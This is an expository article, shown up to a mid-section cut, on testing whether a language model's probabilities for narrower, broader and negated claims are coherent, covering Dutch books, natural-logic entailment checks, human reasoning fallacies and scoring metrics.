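# Do a language model's probabilities fit together? Tests with narrower claims, broader claims and negations

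## What must a model's probabilities satisfy when claims are logically related?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. People increasingly ask these models for probabilities, such as how likely a recession is next year or how likely a disputed claim about the past is to be true. The model usually answers with a number, which is hard to check because a forecast of 60% is compatible with the event either happening or not happening.

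Researchers can detect some errors in a model's probabilities without knowing what happens. If a model gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of rain with thunder, the two probabilities are inconsistent whether or not it rains. Paired-claim tests look for this kind of inconsistency. A researcher asks a model for the probability of a *base claim* and, in a separate query, for the probability of a second claim that is narrower, broader or the exact negation. Probability theory limits how the two answers can relate, and a pair that breaks those limits is called a *violation*.

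Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, built a dataset in which every base claim comes with a narrower claim, a broader claim and a negation. One base claim is that, in a typical human population, left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people.

A *narrower claim*, or specialisation, entails the base claim, so whenever the narrower claim is true, the base claim is too. Adding a condition is the usual way to make one. Freedman and Toni mention a version in which left-handed people are also more than twice as tall, but they reject it as a test item. Almost any system would give it a probability near zero, so passing would prove very little. A more believable condition, such as left-handed people also earning slightly more on average, makes a harder test.

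A *broader claim*, or generalisation, is one that the base claim entails. An example here is that left-handed people have the same average IQ or a slightly higher one. The *complement* is true exactly when the base claim is false. It covers equal averages, a lower average for left-handed people and, less obviously, a *much* higher average, because the base claim includes the word "slightly".

### Two rules from three axioms

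We can treat a claim as the set of possible situations in which it is true. A probability distribution gives each situation a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and a claim's probability is the total weight of the situations in its set. Only four kinds of situation matter for the four claims about handedness. The weights below are invented.

| Left-handed people, compared with right-handed people | Weight | Narrower | Base | Broader | Complement |
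|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher IQ and slightly higher earnings | 0.10 | true | true | true | false |
| Slightly higher IQ, anything else on earnings | 0.15 | false | true | true | false |
| Same IQ | 0.35 | false | false | true | true |
| Lower IQ, or much higher IQ | 0.40 | false | false | false | true |
| **Probability of the claim** | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Other weights would give other probabilities, but the narrower claim could never be more probable than the base claim, and the probabilities of the base claim and its complement would always add up to one. Both facts follow from the standard axioms of probability, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933. Under these axioms, no probability is negative, a claim that must be true has probability one, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum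 of their probabilities.

Take complements first. A and not-A cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so

P(A) + P(not A) = P(A or not A) = 1.

This is *complementarity*. Now suppose that a claim A′ entails A. The situations in which A is true then fall into two groups that do not overlap: those in which A′ is true as well, and those in which it is not. By the additivity axiom,

P(A) = P(A′) + P(A and not A′).

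The last term cannot be negative, so P(A′) ≤ P(A). This is *monotonicity*.

Freedman and Toni list specialisation and generalisation as separate properties and score them separately, but both require the same inequality. In the specialisation test, the base claim is A and the new claim is A′. The generalisation test swaps these roles. If a model passes one test more often than the other, the cause therefore lies in the claims or in the model.

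Complementarity is much more demanding than monotonicity. It requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to sum to exactly one. A model's answers can sum to more or less than that, which is why Freedman and Toni allow some room for noise. Monotonicity only requires the probabilities to be in the right order. A program that picked its probabilities at random would get the order right about half the time but would almost never produce a sum of exactly one.

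### When is a tie a mistake?

In the derivation of monotonicity, the gap between P(A) and P(A′) is the probability that A is true and A′ is not. If that probability is zero, P(A) and P(A′) are equal. For example, "the coin lands heads" entails "the coin lands heads or turns into a bird", and a model can reasonably assign 0.5 to both. The general rule must therefore be P(A′) ≤ P(A), with strict inequality only if A has a positive probability of being true without A′.

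Freedman and Toni nevertheless test for strict inequality, so a model that gives the same number twice fails. They argue that in their dataset the difference between the two claims always has some chance of being true. In the handedness example the difference is that the two groups have the same IQ, which they take to be clearly possible. (They describe the broader claim as the "conjunction" of this difference with the base claim. The argument needs a disjunction: one *or* the other.)

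They are right on an ordinary reading, because people who say that two groups have the same average IQ mean that the averages are about equal, which could well be true. Read strictly, though, "the same" means equal to the last decimal place. Two large groups would hardly ever have exactly equal averages, so the leftover's probability would be close to zero. Rounding can also produce ties, since a model that answers in steps of five percentage points will often give the same number for two claims whose probabilities differ by two points. A tie is therefore weaker evidence than a reversal. No probability distribution fits a reversed pair, whereas a tie conflicts only with the further assumption that the leftover has a noticeable chance.

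### A guaranteed gain

A bet shows what is wrong with a reversed pair. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the claim probability 0.7 should regard 0.7 as a fair price to buy or sell the ticket. Now suppose a model gives 0.7 to the narrower claim about left-handed people and 0.5 to the broader one, and a bettor can trade at those prices. The bettor sells half a ticket on the narrower claim for 0.35 and buys half a ticket on the broader one for 0.25. The bettor then has 0.10 left over before anyone knows whether either claim is true.

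| What turns out to be true | Cash in hand | Bettor pays on the narrower claim | Bettor receives on the broader claim | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Only the broader claim | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Neither claim | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The bettor would lose only if the narrower claim were true and the broader one false, which cannot happen. The half tickets keep the total stake at one unit, so profits from different sets of answers are comparable. If the narrower claim has the higher probability, the guaranteed gain is half the difference between the two probabilities.

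The same argument applies to a claim and its negation, whose probabilities must add up to 1. A supplement on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who assigns 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on each for a total of $1.02, and each ticket pays $1 if it wins. Exactly one ticket will win, so the agent is certain to lose two cents.

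A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to the person whose stated probabilities set the prices. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book is possible exactly when those probabilities break the rules of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives the theorem in a form that suits language models. For any finite collection of events, the probabilities someone states allow no Dutch book if and only if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. Probabilities that meet this condition are *coherent*.

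Half of the theorem is easy to see. If the stated probabilities come from some distribution, each ticket's price is its average payoff under that distribution, so every bet and every combination of bets gains nothing on average. A combination that made money in every situation would also make money on average, so no such combination exists. The other half guarantees that when the probabilities do not come from any distribution, a bettor can always find a combination that makes money in every situation. This combination is simple when a single axiom is broken. For example, if two claims exclude each other and the ticket on "one or the other" costs less than the two separate tickets combined, the bettor buys that ticket and sells the other two. If it costs more, the bettor sells it and buys the other two.

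For a base claim with one narrower claim, one broader claim and a complement, it is enough to check the two rules. Suppose the probabilities of the narrower, base and broader claims are in ascending order, and the probabilities of the base claim and its complement sum to one. Then we can weight the four kinds of situation in the first table by the narrower claim's probability, the base claim's probability minus the narrower claim's, the broader claim's probability minus the base claim's, and one minus the broader claim's probability. These weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so a distribution with the given probabilities exists.

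In larger sets of claims, a model's probabilities can pass every narrower-and-broader comparison and still be incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1. Monotonicity holds, since each half is less probable than the whole, but the halves add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each half and sells a third of a ticket on the whole gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

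The bets in these experiments are imaginary, and Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only to measure how badly a model's probabilities fit together. This avoids an old difficulty with Dutch books as an argument about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent agent need not lose money, since the agent can refuse to bet or can meet a bookmaker who takes the wrong side of the trades and hands over a sure gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek has called a set of trades with this guaranteed gain a "Czech book". In either case, the agent's probabilities still match no distribution.

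A violation is more excusable when the respondent does not see the logic involved, or when their information or viewpoint changes between the two questions. A person who cannot tell whether a complicated statement is a logical truth may sensibly give it a probability of 0.5, although the axioms require 1. Someone may likewise fail to see that one claim entails another, so a paired-claim test is fairest when the entailment is obvious. A person who hears a weather report between the two questions may well give answers that do not fit together. For models, Andrews proposes fixing one role for a whole batch of questions, because it is not clear that a model's answers as a cautious doctor should agree with its answers as a stock trader.

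### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence concerns only how a model's probabilities relate to one another, while *calibration* and *accuracy* also depend on which claims are true. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. Accuracy is how close the individual probabilities are to what happened. It is often measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

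A model can be well calibrated and accurate and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives 0.9 to ten claims, nine of which turn out true, and 0.8 to ten more, eight of which turn out true. It is perfectly calibrated on these twenty claims, and its Brier score is 0.125. But one of the true claims at 0.9 was that a team would win the cup final by at least two goals, and one of the true claims at 0.8 was that the same team would win. The model has violated monotonicity, which can't be detected from its calibration or Brier score.

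Poor calibration can occur alone. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to each of ten true claims and 0.1 to each complement. Every pair sums to one, and the Brier score is an excellent 0.01, but the model is underconfident because all the claims it put at 90% were true.

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated. If the forecaster also gives a 70% chance of no rain each day, the forecasts are coherent too. But they are little help in deciding whether to take an umbrella today, and their Brier score of 0.21 is barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

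Probabilities can be coherent even when they have no connection to reality. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. Many people would bet against this forecaster, but none of them could build a Dutch book.

### Testing without an answer key

Measuring calibration or accuracy requires known outcomes, which many questions lack. The claims in Freedman and Toni's dataset, for example, have no settled truth value. Freedman and Toni are interested in what they call "objective" uncertainty, meaning how probable a state of the world is, regardless of what the one giving the probability knows. One of their examples is what the first inhabitants of America ate. Researchers infer this from carbon isotopes in bone samples, but the measurements are imprecise, and so is the supporting evidence about the climate. A tester can still check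 whether a model's probabilities about those diets contradict each other, without knowing what people actually ate.

Forecasts can't be scored for accuracy until the outcome is known, but they can be tested for consistency right away. Andrews and Sarkar asked for probabilities about a stock's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, assuming the company was still listed. At each distance, the answers allowed a guaranteed profit averaging between 0.007 and 0.008 per unit staked.

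A model may have seen the outcomes of past events in its training text, in which case a good accuracy score reflects memory more than forecasting. In a coherence test, memory cannot falsely suggest incoherence, because a model that had memorised the outcomes would show none, as Andrews and Sarkar note. But such a model would pass without having forecast anything, so a pass on old questions deserves some suspicion. Coherence questions are also easy to make in bulk, since nobody has to look up what happened.

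The tester still has to know how the two claims are logically related. If the claim labelled "narrower" does not entail the base claim, a model that gives it the higher probability may not have made a mistake.

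## How can a tester be sure which of two claims must be more probable?

A tester can check whether claim X entails claim Y by looking for a possible situation in which X is true and Y is false. If there is none, X entails Y and cannot be more probable than Y. If each claim could be true while the other is false, neither entails the other, and the pair cannot be used to test monotonicity, even if one claim looks much narrower.

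The tester has to check that one whole sentence entails the other, because a broader word doesn't always make a broader claim. "Bird" is a broader word than "robin", since all robins are birds, and "some robins in the park will survive the winter" entails "some birds in the park will survive the winter". With "all", the direction reverses. If all the birds survive, so do all the robins, but the robins could survive while the sparrows die. The claim about all the birds is therefore the narrower one, and it must not get the higher probability.

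With "most", a claim about the robins neither implies nor follows from the same claim about the birds. Suppose the park has three robins and twenty sparrows. If only the sparrows survive, most of the birds have survived but most of the robins have not. If only the robins survive, the reverse is true.

### Upward and downward positions

*Natural logic* studies the inferences that people can draw from the wording of ordinary sentences, without translating the sentences into symbols. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, trace it to Aristotle and credit the logicians Johan van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia with its modern revival. A word is in an *upward position* if the original sentence entails the sentence made by replacing that word with a broader one. It is in a *downward position* if the original entails the sentence made by replacing it with a narrower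 one. "Robins" is in an upward position in the claim about some robins, and "birds" is in a downward position in the claim about all birds.

*Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) lists the directions for common English quantifiers, many of which have different directions in their two slots. "Every aardvark sees a hyena" entails both "every brave aardvark sees a hyena" and "every aardvark sees a carnivore", so "every" is downward in its first slot and upward in its second. "Most" has no direction in its first slot but is upward in its second, because "most robins sing loudly" entails "most robins sing". "Exactly three" has no direction in either slot.

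In each row below, the claim on the left entails the claim on the right and so cannot be more probable.

| Narrower claim | Broader claim | Source of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Some robins will survive | Some birds will survive | "some" |
| All birds will survive | All robins will survive | "all" |
| Mary didn't eat cookies | Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies | "not" |
| At most five birds will survive | At most five robins will survive | "at most", applied to a noun |
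| The strike will last at most two weeks | The strike will last at most six weeks | "at most", with a changed number |
| The strike will last more than six weeks | The strike will last more than two weeks | "more than" |
| The drug works better than every rival | The drug works better than every European rival | comparison with "every" |
| The treaty will take effect by 2030 | The treaty will take effect by 2035 | deadline |
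| The treaty will not take effect by 2035 | The treaty will not take effect by 2030 | deadline under "not" |

A claim with a later deadline must be at least as probable as the same claim with an earlier one, because whatever has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2035. This no longer holds if "by" becomes "in", since a treaty that takes effect in 2030 does not take effect in 2035. It also doesn't hold for conditions that come and go, such as unemployment standing above 6% at the end of the year. The order reverses for conditions that must last, because a minister who stays in office until 2035 has also stayed until 2030. With numbers, "The firm will hire 200 people" entails "the firm will hire 100 people" only if the reader takes each number to mean "at least".

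The cookie example comes from *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021), which also lists "nobody" and "rarely" among the expressions that create downward positions. The paper describes a convenient test for such positions, since English usually allows "any" or "ever" there. For example, "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is fine, but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. The test is only approximate, and questions also allow "any" ("Did Mary eat any cookies?"), so a tester should apply it to the statement rather than the forecasting question.

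Longer sentences can reverse the direction more than once. Van Benthem proposed a procedure for tracking these reversals, which Sánchez Valencia worked out. It starts with a plus sign for the whole sentence and moves inwards through the grammar, switching the sign at every downward slot. MacCartney and Manning apply the idea to "nobody can enter without pants". "Nobody" switches the sign to minus and "without" switches it back to plus, so "pants" is in an upward position and the sentence entails "nobody can enter without clothes". If a word is inside a slot with no direction, such as the first slot of "most", the tester has to discard the pair.

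A tester can avoid most of this by joining whole sentences. "A and C" always entails A, and A always entails "A or C". Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the first of these the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. But the added words must be joined to the whole sentence, not just part of it. "Nobody will resign, and the minister will apologise" is narrower than "nobody will resign", but "nobody will resign and apologise" is broader, because it is also true if someone resigns without apologising.

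### The inclusion fallacy

People make systematic mistakes on pairs like these. Shafir, Smith and Osherson (1990), in *Typicality and reasoning fallacies*, asked 40 University of Michigan students to imagine interviewing a varied group of people in a shopping mall. The students gave probabilities for 20 statements, such as "every single lawyer in the group is conservative" and "every single labor-union lawyer in the group is conservative". The statements formed 15 pairs, each with one statement about a category and one about a subcategory. In each pair, the first entails the second, so the first cannot be more probable.

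On average, the students gave that statement the higher probability in 10.1 of the 15 pairs, and every student made the error at least once. The mean difference in the wrong direction was 0.08. Shafir and colleagues named this error the *inclusion fallacy*.

Before the task, a short tutorial contrasted the probability that every car on a highway is American-made with the proportion of cars that are. The students evidently grasped the difference, since their average answers were 0.16 for the probability and 0.60 for the proportion. All 20 statements were on one page, and the students could look back at their earlier answers. Random slips do not explain the result either, because someone with coherent probabilities who made random errors should reverse no more than about half of the pairs.

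When 47 students at MIT did the same task, they reversed only 5.6 of the 15 pairs on average. That count alone could be noise, but the mean difference was still 0.04 in the wrong direction. These students also rated how typical each adjective was of each group. The error tended to be larger when the adjective fitted the category much better than the subcategory, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 15 pairs. The error was largest for "strong". The students gave a probability of 0.50 that every single athlete in the group was strong, but 0.295 that every single unsuccessful athlete was. They seem to have judged how well the adjective fitted the noun and reported that as a probability.

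*The inverse conjunction fallacy* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2006) describes the same pattern with furniture. People often believed that something was true of all sofas without believing it was true of all uncomfortable handmade sofas.

People show a related preference when they are told that all robins have an ulnar artery. They find "so all birds have one" a stronger argument than "so all penguins have one". Cevolani, Coraci and De Benedetto (2025), in *Truthlikeness and the inclusion fallacy*, argue that a reasoner may sensibly prefer a bold conclusion which, if true, would teach them more about birds. That is a fair defence of someone comparing arguments or choosing a hypothesis to work with. It doesn't justify the answers of Shafir's students, because they were asked about probability, and being informative doesn't make a claim more probable.

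### Pairs that only look narrower or broader

The wording "every single" matters because English speakers often leave the quantifier out. People accept a *generic* sentence such as "Birds fly" even though penguins do not fly. Hampton (2012), in *Thinking Intuitively*, contrasts the generic "Ducks lay eggs" with the quantified "All U.S. presidents are male". Someone can give a probability near 1 to "ducks lay eggs" and near 0 to "male ducks lay eggs" without contradiction, because the generic sentence does not claim that every duck lays eggs.

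Claims about averages have a similar problem. The claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ doesn't imply the same claim about left-handed surgeons, or follow from it, because a group's average can be high while a subgroup's is low. A tester therefore can't infer which claim must be more probable from the fact that one covers a narrower group.

An extra adjective usually narrows a description, but MacCartney and Manning point out exceptions. A former student is not a student, and an alleged spy may or may not be a spy. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2014) add an example with an ordinal, where "he is our first black President" does not entail "he is our first President". A claim with a verb of opinion may also fail to entail the same claim about a broader category. A person who thinks tangoing is fun may not think dancing is fun, because they may hate every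 other kind.

A tester who adds a detail can mistakenly replace part of the base claim. If the base claim is that inflation will be between 2% and 3%, "between 2% and 2.5%" is narrower. "Between 3.1% and 3.2%" is more precise but incompatible with the base claim, so its probability could correctly be higher or lower. Changing "slightly higher" to "much higher" in the handedness claim also replaces part of the claim instead of narrowing it.

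A harder trap to spot is that adding detail to a "given that" clause can either raise or lower a probability. Suppose that heavy rain has a probability of 0.10 and light rain 0.30, and that the organisers of a match will cancel it with probability 0.90 in heavy rain and 0.37 in light rain. Given rain of either kind, the probability of cancellation is about 0.50. It is coherent for this probability to rise when the condition is narrowed to heavy rain and to fall when it is narrowed to light rain.

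Sentences with "if" are worse, because they have two readings. In elementary logic, "if it rains, the organisers will cancel" is false only when it rains and they don't cancel. On this reading, narrowing the condition can never lower the probability, which is about 0.80 for rain, 0.81 for light rain and 0.99 for heavy rain. A respondent who instead gives the probability of cancellation given each condition will answer 0.50, 0.37 and 0.90. The drop from rain to light rain then looks like a violation, although the respondent has done nothing wrong.

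There is evidence that language models lean towards the conditional reading, though imperfectly. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, presented 144 "if" sentences to two sizes each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. All four models' ratings rose with the probability of the outcome given the condition. In most of the models, ratings also depended on whether the condition was relevant to the outcome. Relevance matters to people too, who find "if Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" odd even when the TV is almost certain to work. After accounting for conditional probability, the larger Qwen model, prompted without examples, rated sentences with a supporting condition 0.30 higher than sentences with an irrelevant one, on a scale with a range of 1. A tester who uses "if" pairs is therefore measuring both the model's coherence and how it interprets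 "if".

Conditional probabilities have their own rule, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) score it separately from the rule for entailment. Since P(A) is at most one, a tester can be sure that "rain and cancellation" is never more probable than "cancellation, given rain".

A tester can also add detail to the background story instead of the claim. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), which tests whether models favour good or bad outcomes, tried both kinds of change on five models. When the claim became narrower, the models broke the rule in 0–10% of cases. When the background gained evidence that ought to raise or lower the probability, the answers moved the wrong way in 27–47% of cases. These error rates are not comparable, because no axiom requires good news to raise an estimate. Its effect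 depends on what else the respondent believes.

### Opposites that leave something out

A tester can mistake a claim's opposite for its complement. "Left-handed people have a higher average IQ" and "left-handed people have a lower average IQ" are opposites, but both are false if the averages are equal. Claims that cannot both be true but can both be false are *contraries*. MacCartney and Manning note that most pairs of antonyms, such as hot and cold, are contraries. The complement of "all the guests will come" is "at least one guest will stay away", while "none of the guests will come" is only a contrary.

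MacCartney and Manning sort pairs of expressions into seven relations, counting each direction of entailment as a separate relation. If we turn their examples into claims about an unknown thing ("it is a crow", "it is a bird"), the axioms of probability give a rule for all but one of the relations.

| Relation | Example | Rule for the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | They are equal |
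| Entailment, either way | crow, bird | "Crow" is at most "bird" |
| Complements | human, nonhuman | They sum to exactly 1 |
| Contraries | cat, dog | They sum to at most 1 |
| Cover (at least one is true) | animal, nonhuman | They sum to at least 1 |
| No logical relation | hungry, hippo | No rule |

Contraries can therefore expose a violation only when their probabilities add up to more than 1. If a model gives 0.6 to a higher average and 0.6 to a lower one, the total is 1.2, which breaks the rule. If it gives 0.3 to each, the remaining 0.4 may be its probability that the averages are equal.

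Cho and Koshiyama introduce their method with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, and they treat the missing 15 points as a distortion. That is right only if success and failure cover every outcome, and a startup might also survive for years without doing either. Their scenarios include a pair that does cover every outcome, "passes the exam" and "does not pass the exam".

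### Checking pairs or building them

Mislabeled pairs can make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose one pair in ten has the wrong label, and in half of those a coherent model gives the supposedly narrower claim the higher probability. The model will then appear to break the rule on 5% of the pairs.

OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the three companion claims for each of the 517 base claims. Freedman and Toni then checked all 1,551 drafts by hand and corrected those that did not meet the definition. A careful reader can handle everyday wording and notice, for instance, that "slightly higher" excludes "much higher".

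A checker who asks which claim seems more likely may make the same errors as the students in Michigan, including the inclusion fallacy. It is safer to look for a situation in which the narrower claim is true and the base claim is false. Shafir and colleagues remark that people who rate "A and B" as more probable than B sometimes regret it once someone reminds them that the first implies the second. This suggests that people can see an entailment when they look for it, even if they don't use it when judging probabilities.

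For larger collections, a second model can do the checking. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to write sets of related forecasting questions, then passed each set to another model call, which rejected it if the questions did not have the intended relation. The check had to include each question's detailed conditions for deciding the outcome, because two questions can look like exact negations while their conditions leave a case that counts for neither. When combining unrelated questions, they also had a model score how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the 200 best of 2,000 candidate combinations for each rule. This was meant to remove odd combinations, such as SpaceX's value given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

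Checking pairs of claims with a model takes little effort, but the checker may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Paleka and colleagues, for example, also tested their checker, GPT-4o, as a forecaster. If a model misreads a negation both when checking and when forecasting, a faulty pair can remain in the test.

A program that follows the rules of natural logic would not share those blind spots. MacCartney and Manning's program, NatLog, tries to turn one sentence into another by small edits and works out the logical effect of each. On a standard set of inference problems, it was right 70% of the time, and when it reported an entailment, it was right 89% of the time. It got only one of the quantifier problems wrong. On longer, more natural passages, its accuracy fell to 59%. The 89% matters most because a tester can safely discard good pairs, but a tester who relied on NatLog alone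 would still accept about one bad pair for every eight good ones. *MonaLog* (2019) presents a later program of this type that also works on the surface of the sentence and uses as little background knowledge as possible.

The surest method is to build the claims from parts whose relations are fixed in advance. Andrews and Sarkar built their stock-return questions from four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Each selection of bins makes a claim, which gives 14 claims if we leave out the selections with no bins and all four. Among these are 36 pairs in which one claim entails the other and seven pairs of complements. One claim is narrower than another exactly when the other includes all of its bins and at least one more, so nobody has to check the wording for hidden ambiguities. Claims that an event will happen by different deadlines work the same way, provided that only the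 date changes.

A tester can also use labels instead of bins. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used items that each had exactly three possible labels. For medical research questions, these were affirmative, negative and inconclusive. Every query repeated the definitions and stated that exactly one label applied, which ruled out a fourth possibility. "The label is inconclusive" entails "the label is either inconclusive or negative", which here means the same as "the label is not affirmative". Each item gives twelve comparisons for testing monotonicity.

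The original labels were yes, no and maybe. Li and colleagues renamed them to avoid asking whether the label was "not no", but "not negative" is still a double negative that a model might take to mean "affirmative". They therefore repeated their main comparison without such labels.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, took labels from existing two-level classifications. One of them sorts 150 kinds of user request into ten domains, and each specific request entails its domain. The scheme guarantees this, but the model has to recognise it from the label, which may be hard with a label like "Entity: cremat", an unexplained abbreviation for creative works in another of Joy's datasets. Joy also asked models to assume a broad category before choosing a specific label, but warns that this changes both the instructions and the available choices, so the models may interpret the question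 differently.

Testers can be certain how two claims are logically related if they construct the claims to have that relation, but this limits the variety of claims they can test. A test using four bins of stock returns cannot show how a model handles a disputed claim about ancient diets. For claims of that kind, hand checking is still hard to replace.

### How far apart should the claims be?

A valid pair of claims can still be a poor test if the gap between their probabilities is too large, as in the example of left-handed people who were also twice as tall.

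If a detail has probability *q* when the base claim A is true, the narrower claim has probability *q* × P(A), and the gap between the two claims is (1 − *q*) × P(A). The same detail therefore makes a harder test when the base claim is improbable. If *q* is 0.5, the gap is 0.40 for a base claim with probability 0.80 but only 0.05 for one with probability 0.10. The tester can only estimate the gap beforehand, because it depends on the model's own probabilities.

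Besides the gap, the fit between the added detail and the base category affects how difficult a pair is. In another experiment, Shafir and colleagues described Julie, an athletic woman with a degree in physical education. Students gave a probability of 0.152 that she was a librarian and 0.377 that she was a librarian who taught aerobics in the evenings. With "ski instructor" in place of "librarian", the figures were 0.544 and 0.578. Across 14 such descriptions, the average error was 0.13 when the added detail suited the person but clashed with the base category, and 0.03 when the detail and the category were compatible. A detail that makes an unlikely story more believable therefore makes a much harder test than one chosen at random.

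At the other extreme, variation between a model's answers can hide a tiny gap. Paleka and colleagues remark that nobody should discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Suppose a coherent model's answers vary independently around their average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the true gap is two points, the model will put the claims in the wrong order about 32% of the time. At five points this falls to about 12%, and at ten points to about 1%. Asking for more decimal places, as Andrews and Sarkar did, prevents ties caused by rounding but does not reduce this variation.

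## How is a violation scored, and how much of it is noise?

A paired-claim test produces a long list of probabilities, which the tester has to turn into a score. One model can have fewer violations than another but larger ones, so which model looks better can depend on whether the tester counts violations or measures their size. In the invented example below, *p* is the probability of the base claim, *p′* that of the narrower claim and *n* that of the complement.

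| Base claim | Added in the narrower claim | p | p′ | n | p + n − 1 | p′ − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain tomorrow | with thunder | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.40 |
| The mayor will win re-election | and serve a full term | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0 |
| The strike will end this week | with a pay rise | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| The merger will go through | without job cuts | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.85 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
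| The rocket will lift off on Friday | and reach orbit | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.15 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

### Counting violations and measuring their size

The simplest score for monotonicity is the *pass rate*, the share of pairs in the right order. The rain and merger pairs pass, the strike and rocket pairs fail, and the mayor pair is a tie. The pass rate is 60% if a tie counts as a pass and 40% if it counts as a failure.

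A pass rate gives the same weight to a tiny reversal and a huge one. To measure the size of reversals, Li and colleagues take the mean of max(0, p′ − p), the amount by which the narrower claim's probability is too high, or zero if the order is right. In the example this is (0.10 + 0.05)/5 = 0.03. Without the "max", the rain pair's −0.40 would cancel out both reversals.

For complements, Freedman and Toni report the share of pairs whose sum differs from 100% by more than 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. In the example these shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. Lower shares are better, unlike the pass rate for monotonicity. If the tester counted differences of *at least* five points, the merger and rocket pairs would also fail, and the first share would double to 80%. Such borderline cases are common when a model answers in steps of five percentage points.

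The mean of |p + n − 1|, which is 0.10 in the example, needs no tolerance. The signed mean, which averages p + n − 1 without taking absolute values, shows whether the totals tend to be too high or too low. A positive value means that the model gives claims and their complements too much total probability on average. In the example the signed mean is exactly zero, because the strike pair's −0.25 offsets the other misses. If it were also 0.10, every miss would be in the same direction.

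Someone who acts on any claim with a probability above 0.5 may care most about pairs in which *p* and *n* fall on the same side of 0.5, so that (p − 0.5)(n − 0.5) > 0. The mayor pair would lead them to expect both that the mayor will win and that the mayor won't. The strike pair would lead them to reject both the claim and its complement. These two pairs make the same-side rate 40%. This rate is only loosely related to the size of the misses. Answers of 0.51 and 0.52 fall on the same side, though their sum misses 1 by only 0.03, while answers of 0.95 and 0.40 fall on opposite sides and miss by 0.35.

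These scores can rank real systems differently. Li and colleagues compared Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe built to return probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model that wrote out its probabilities. Qwen's probabilities for a claim and its negation missed a sum of 1 by more than 0.10 in 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, but Qwen's mean miss was about twice as large.

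### Turning a violation into a profit

A model's probabilities for a claim and its complement should sum to one, but missing by 0.10 can be minor or serious. If the model gives 0.50 to the claim and 0.60 to the complement, the second answer implies 0.40 for the claim instead of 0.50, which is a modest disagreement. If it gives 0.89 and 0.01, the chance that the claim is false is 11% according to the first answer and 1% according to the second, so an insurer who relied on the lower figure would charge an eleventh as much as one who relied on the higher.

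Paleka and colleagues designed their arbitrage metric to treat these two pairs differently. As in the handedness bet, the model's probabilities serve as prices. At fixed prices, a trader could repeat a winning trade forever, so Paleka and colleagues assume a market maker who moves the price as the trader buys or sells. Under their logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the price of a claim from *a* to *b* gains ln(b/a) if the claim turns out true and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it turns out false.

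For a claim priced at *p* and a complement priced at *n*, the trader moves the prices to *q* and 1 − *q*, which sum to one. The total gain is then

- ln(q/p) + ln(q/(1 − n)) if the claim is true;
- ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + ln((1 − q)/n) if the claim is false.

Raising *q* helps in the true case and hurts in the false case, so the guaranteed gain is greatest when the two are equal. Solving for *q* and substituting it back gives

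V(p, n) = −2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

For 0.50 and 0.60, the roots are √0.20 = 0.4472 and √0.30 = 0.5477. They add up to 0.9949, so V is about 0.010. For 0.89 and 0.01, the roots are √0.8811 = 0.939 and √0.0011 = 0.033. They add up to 0.972, so V is about 0.057, more than five times as large.

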